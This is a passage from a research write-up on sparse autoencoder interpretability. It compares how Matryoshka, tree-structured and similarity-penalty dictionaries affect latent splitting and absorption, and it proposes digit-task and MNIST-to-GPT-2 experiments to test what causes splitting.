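Absorption falls clearly under all three alternatives, most of all in the Matryoshka dictionaries, which reconstruct the activations slightly less well. The average number of latents per letter, which measures splitting, falls only from 1.10 to 1.04, and the confidence intervals overlap. There was also little splitting to reduce, since ordinary training used only two or three extra latents for 26 letters, if the average covers the whole alphabet. These results support the claim that absorption depends heavily on the training objective, but they hardly test whether splitting does.

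*Tree-structured* training builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns latents to parents and lets a child fire only if its parent does. The assignments can change during training. On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents, its dictionaries did about as well as Matryoshka dictionaries on splitting and absorption, and both did better than ordinary TopK.

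Cao and colleagues also show why nested firing isn't enough to identify a family. One of their latents responds to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". A latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" appeared to be its child, because the time latent was weakly active on those words. Another latent fired on 20% of all tokens and seemed to be the parent of many unrelated latents.

They therefore also train a linear probe to detect when the child fires, and require the directions of both parent and child to be among the five closest to the probe's direction. The political latent fails this test because the time latent's direction is not very similar to that of the political latent's probe. Many more pairs passed in tree-structured dictionaries than in the other designs. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time, so the children did divide their parent's inputs.

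However, a new objective introduces its own bias. In a tree, a child can fire only when its assigned parent fires. This design rules out a complete gap between the two, so low absorption there is little evidence about the language model. A Matryoshka dictionary's objective likewise encourages general latents even if the network stores only specific features. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress real features whose directions are moderately similar.

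Their own checks show that a worse dictionary can get a better score. When they applied the penalty to all pairs instead of each latent's nearest neighbour, absorption fell sharply, but reconstruction got much worse and the latents became more alike. Even the normal penalty discourages absorption only after the child has taken over enough of the parent's direction, about a tenth at the activity levels typical of their trained dictionaries. Below that share, the penalty slightly favours more overlap.

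The most informative result would be one that holds across several training objectives. If Matryoshka training, a tree and a similarity penalty all keep separate latents for algebra and geometry, the distinction probably isn't a product of one objective. But all three reward sparse reconstruction, so an editing test is still needed. If the child latents merge under a new objective and reconstruction stays the same, the split wasn't needed for reconstruction, though it could still match a distinction that the model uses.

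### A task with a known number of splits

In a language model, we have no correct number of child latents to check against, but in a small task we can. Suppose a network reads four digits and must output the largest. If the sparse autoencoder has ten latents and one is active per input, the natural dictionary has one latent for each possible answer.

A wider dictionary could then separate inputs with the same answer. In a network with one attention layer, the activation at the final position should depend on the last digit, which that position already holds. It should also depend on how many copies of the largest digit there are and on the second-largest value, because attention will probably leak a little onto the runner-up. If the largest digit is m, these three properties can combine in

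m² + 5m + 1

ways. A nine should therefore split into 127 latents, a five into 51, and a zero into only one, because four zeros are the only input whose answer is zero. The total is 520.

The number of latents at intermediate widths depends on which property changes the activations most. If it is the last digit, the dictionary should separate that first, which gives 55 latents in total. If it is the number of copies, the total is 37. A researcher could measure the size of each effect and write down the predicted order of the splits before training any dictionaries.

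Splitting also has a firm upper limit. If the network has no information about position, the order of the first three digits can't affect the activation. Ten possible last digits and 220 possible combinations of the other three therefore give at most 2,200 different activations. With one active latent per input, a dictionary has nothing left to separate once each activation has its own latent.

The training data must contain each answer equally often. In random sequences, the answer is nine 34% of the time and zero only once in 10,000, so a narrow dictionary would perform better by splitting the nines than by giving zero a latent.

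*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that a single ReLU latent can pick out a category only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. If the network arranges the ten answers along a line, the fives lie between the fours and the sixes, so no single ReLU latent can fire on the fives alone. A TopK latent might, because whether it fires also depends on how strongly other latents activate.

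A dictionary of the right size may still miss the predicted categories. In a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, the data had 3,200 features of very unequal frequency, and each dictionary had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. A wrong count in the digit task could therefore mean that training failed. Researchers can check for this by building the predicted dictionary by hand and comparing its loss with the trained one's.

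The task is mainly useful for calibrating the other tests. Only the largest digit affects the correct answer, so if the nines split by their last digit, the split reflects a difference that is real in the activations but that the network doesn't need. If an editing test classified such a split as genuine, researchers would have reason to distrust the same test in a language model.

### A proposed experiment across bottleneck widths

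None of these tests directly shows whether splitting in a small network predicts splitting in a large one. The experiment below is a proposed test of this, and the results given for it are predictions.

The researcher would slant each MNIST digit to the left or right, then train digit classifiers with bottlenecks of 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 neurons, keeping everything else the same. At each width, one network would classify only the digit, and another would classify both the digit and its slant. Both would train on the same images, but only the second would need to use the slant.

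The researcher would then train TopK dictionaries with 4, 16 and 64 latents per neuron on each bottleneck. This gives 12 to 192 latents for three neurons, and 3,072 to 49,152 for a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small, the last step in the series. The dictionaries would allow one or two active latents per input at every width. From 100 neurons upwards, a second set would allow 32 active latents, so the results can be compared with those from ordinary language-model dictionaries.

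Moving from digits to GPT-2 would change both the data and the width. A small language model with a 100-neuron bottleneck would help separate the two effects.

Every layer also needs a featureless control, made of random activations with the same average and the same spread in each direction. For activations spread evenly over all directions, with one active latent, the earlier formula predicts that quadrupling the dictionary should reduce the error by roughly 75% with 3 neurons, 27% with 10, 9% with 30, 3% with 100 and 0.4% with 768. Real activations spread unevenly, so the reductions should be somewhat larger. The main measurement would be how many more parents split in the real layer than in its control.

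If noise causes most splitting, the real layers should behave like their controls, and splitting should fade as the bottleneck widens. But where activations lie on a manifold, varying in only two or three ways within a small patch, splitting should continue however wide the bottleneck is, and the control wouldn't reproduce it.

If finer features cause splitting, latents should split more often than in the control, even in wide layers. They should also split by slant more often in the network that must report slant, and editing a child latent should change the slant that network reports. If latents split by slant equally often in both networks, this would suggest that the images, rather than the network's use of them, determine where latents split.

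If composition is the cause, many latents should represent pairs such as "slanted seven" when only one latent can be active. When two can be active, some of these should separate into a digit latent and a slant latent in layers with enough dimensions. Pair latents should also become more common as the number of latents per neuron rises. Absorption would be measurable only when two or more latents can be active, because a limit of one forces a gap in the "seven" latent, which cannot be active when the "slanted seven" latent is. If absorption is the cause, this gap should remain with a limit of two and shrink with a limit of 32.

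In the last and decisive step, the researcher would use only the digit networks to forecast how much GPT-2's dictionaries will split at each size and L0, publish the forecast, and then train those dictionaries. A successful forecast would be strong evidence that results transfer from small networks to large ones. If the forecast failed for GPT-2 but worked for the small language model with a bottleneck, width would be the likely reason. If it failed for both, the difference between digits and language would be a better explanation, since text contains many more features than images of ten digits.

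The table sets out what each cause predicts for each test.

| Test | Finer features | Composition | Absorption or hedging | Noise or a manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with strict matching | Same children return, unless their features are crowded together | Frequent combinations return | Gaps and mixtures return | Children move, but their region stays |
| Featureless control | More splits than the control | More splits than the control | More gaps or mixtures than the control | Noise matches the control; a manifold exceeds it |
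| Optimal transport | Parent's activity divides among the children | Combination takes part of two latents | Absorbing latent takes part of one latent and all of another; a hedged latent divides between two that can fire together | Parent's activity divides among neighbouring pieces |
| Editing each child | Effects differ as the labels suggest | Effect comes from the ingredients | Absorbing child does some of the parent's work | Effects are alike for noise and change gradually on a manifold |
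| Changed objective | Children remain | Combinations separate | Gaps close, but mixtures may remain | Pieces merge or move |
| Predicted count | Splitting stops at the number of features | Count follows the number of frequent combinations | Gaps increase with the number of specific latents | No natural stop, unless the activations form a few distinct points |
| Wider bottleneck | Splitting continues and follows what the network must report | Combinations separate when more latents can be active | Gaps shrink when many latents can be active | Noise splits fade; manifold splits continue |
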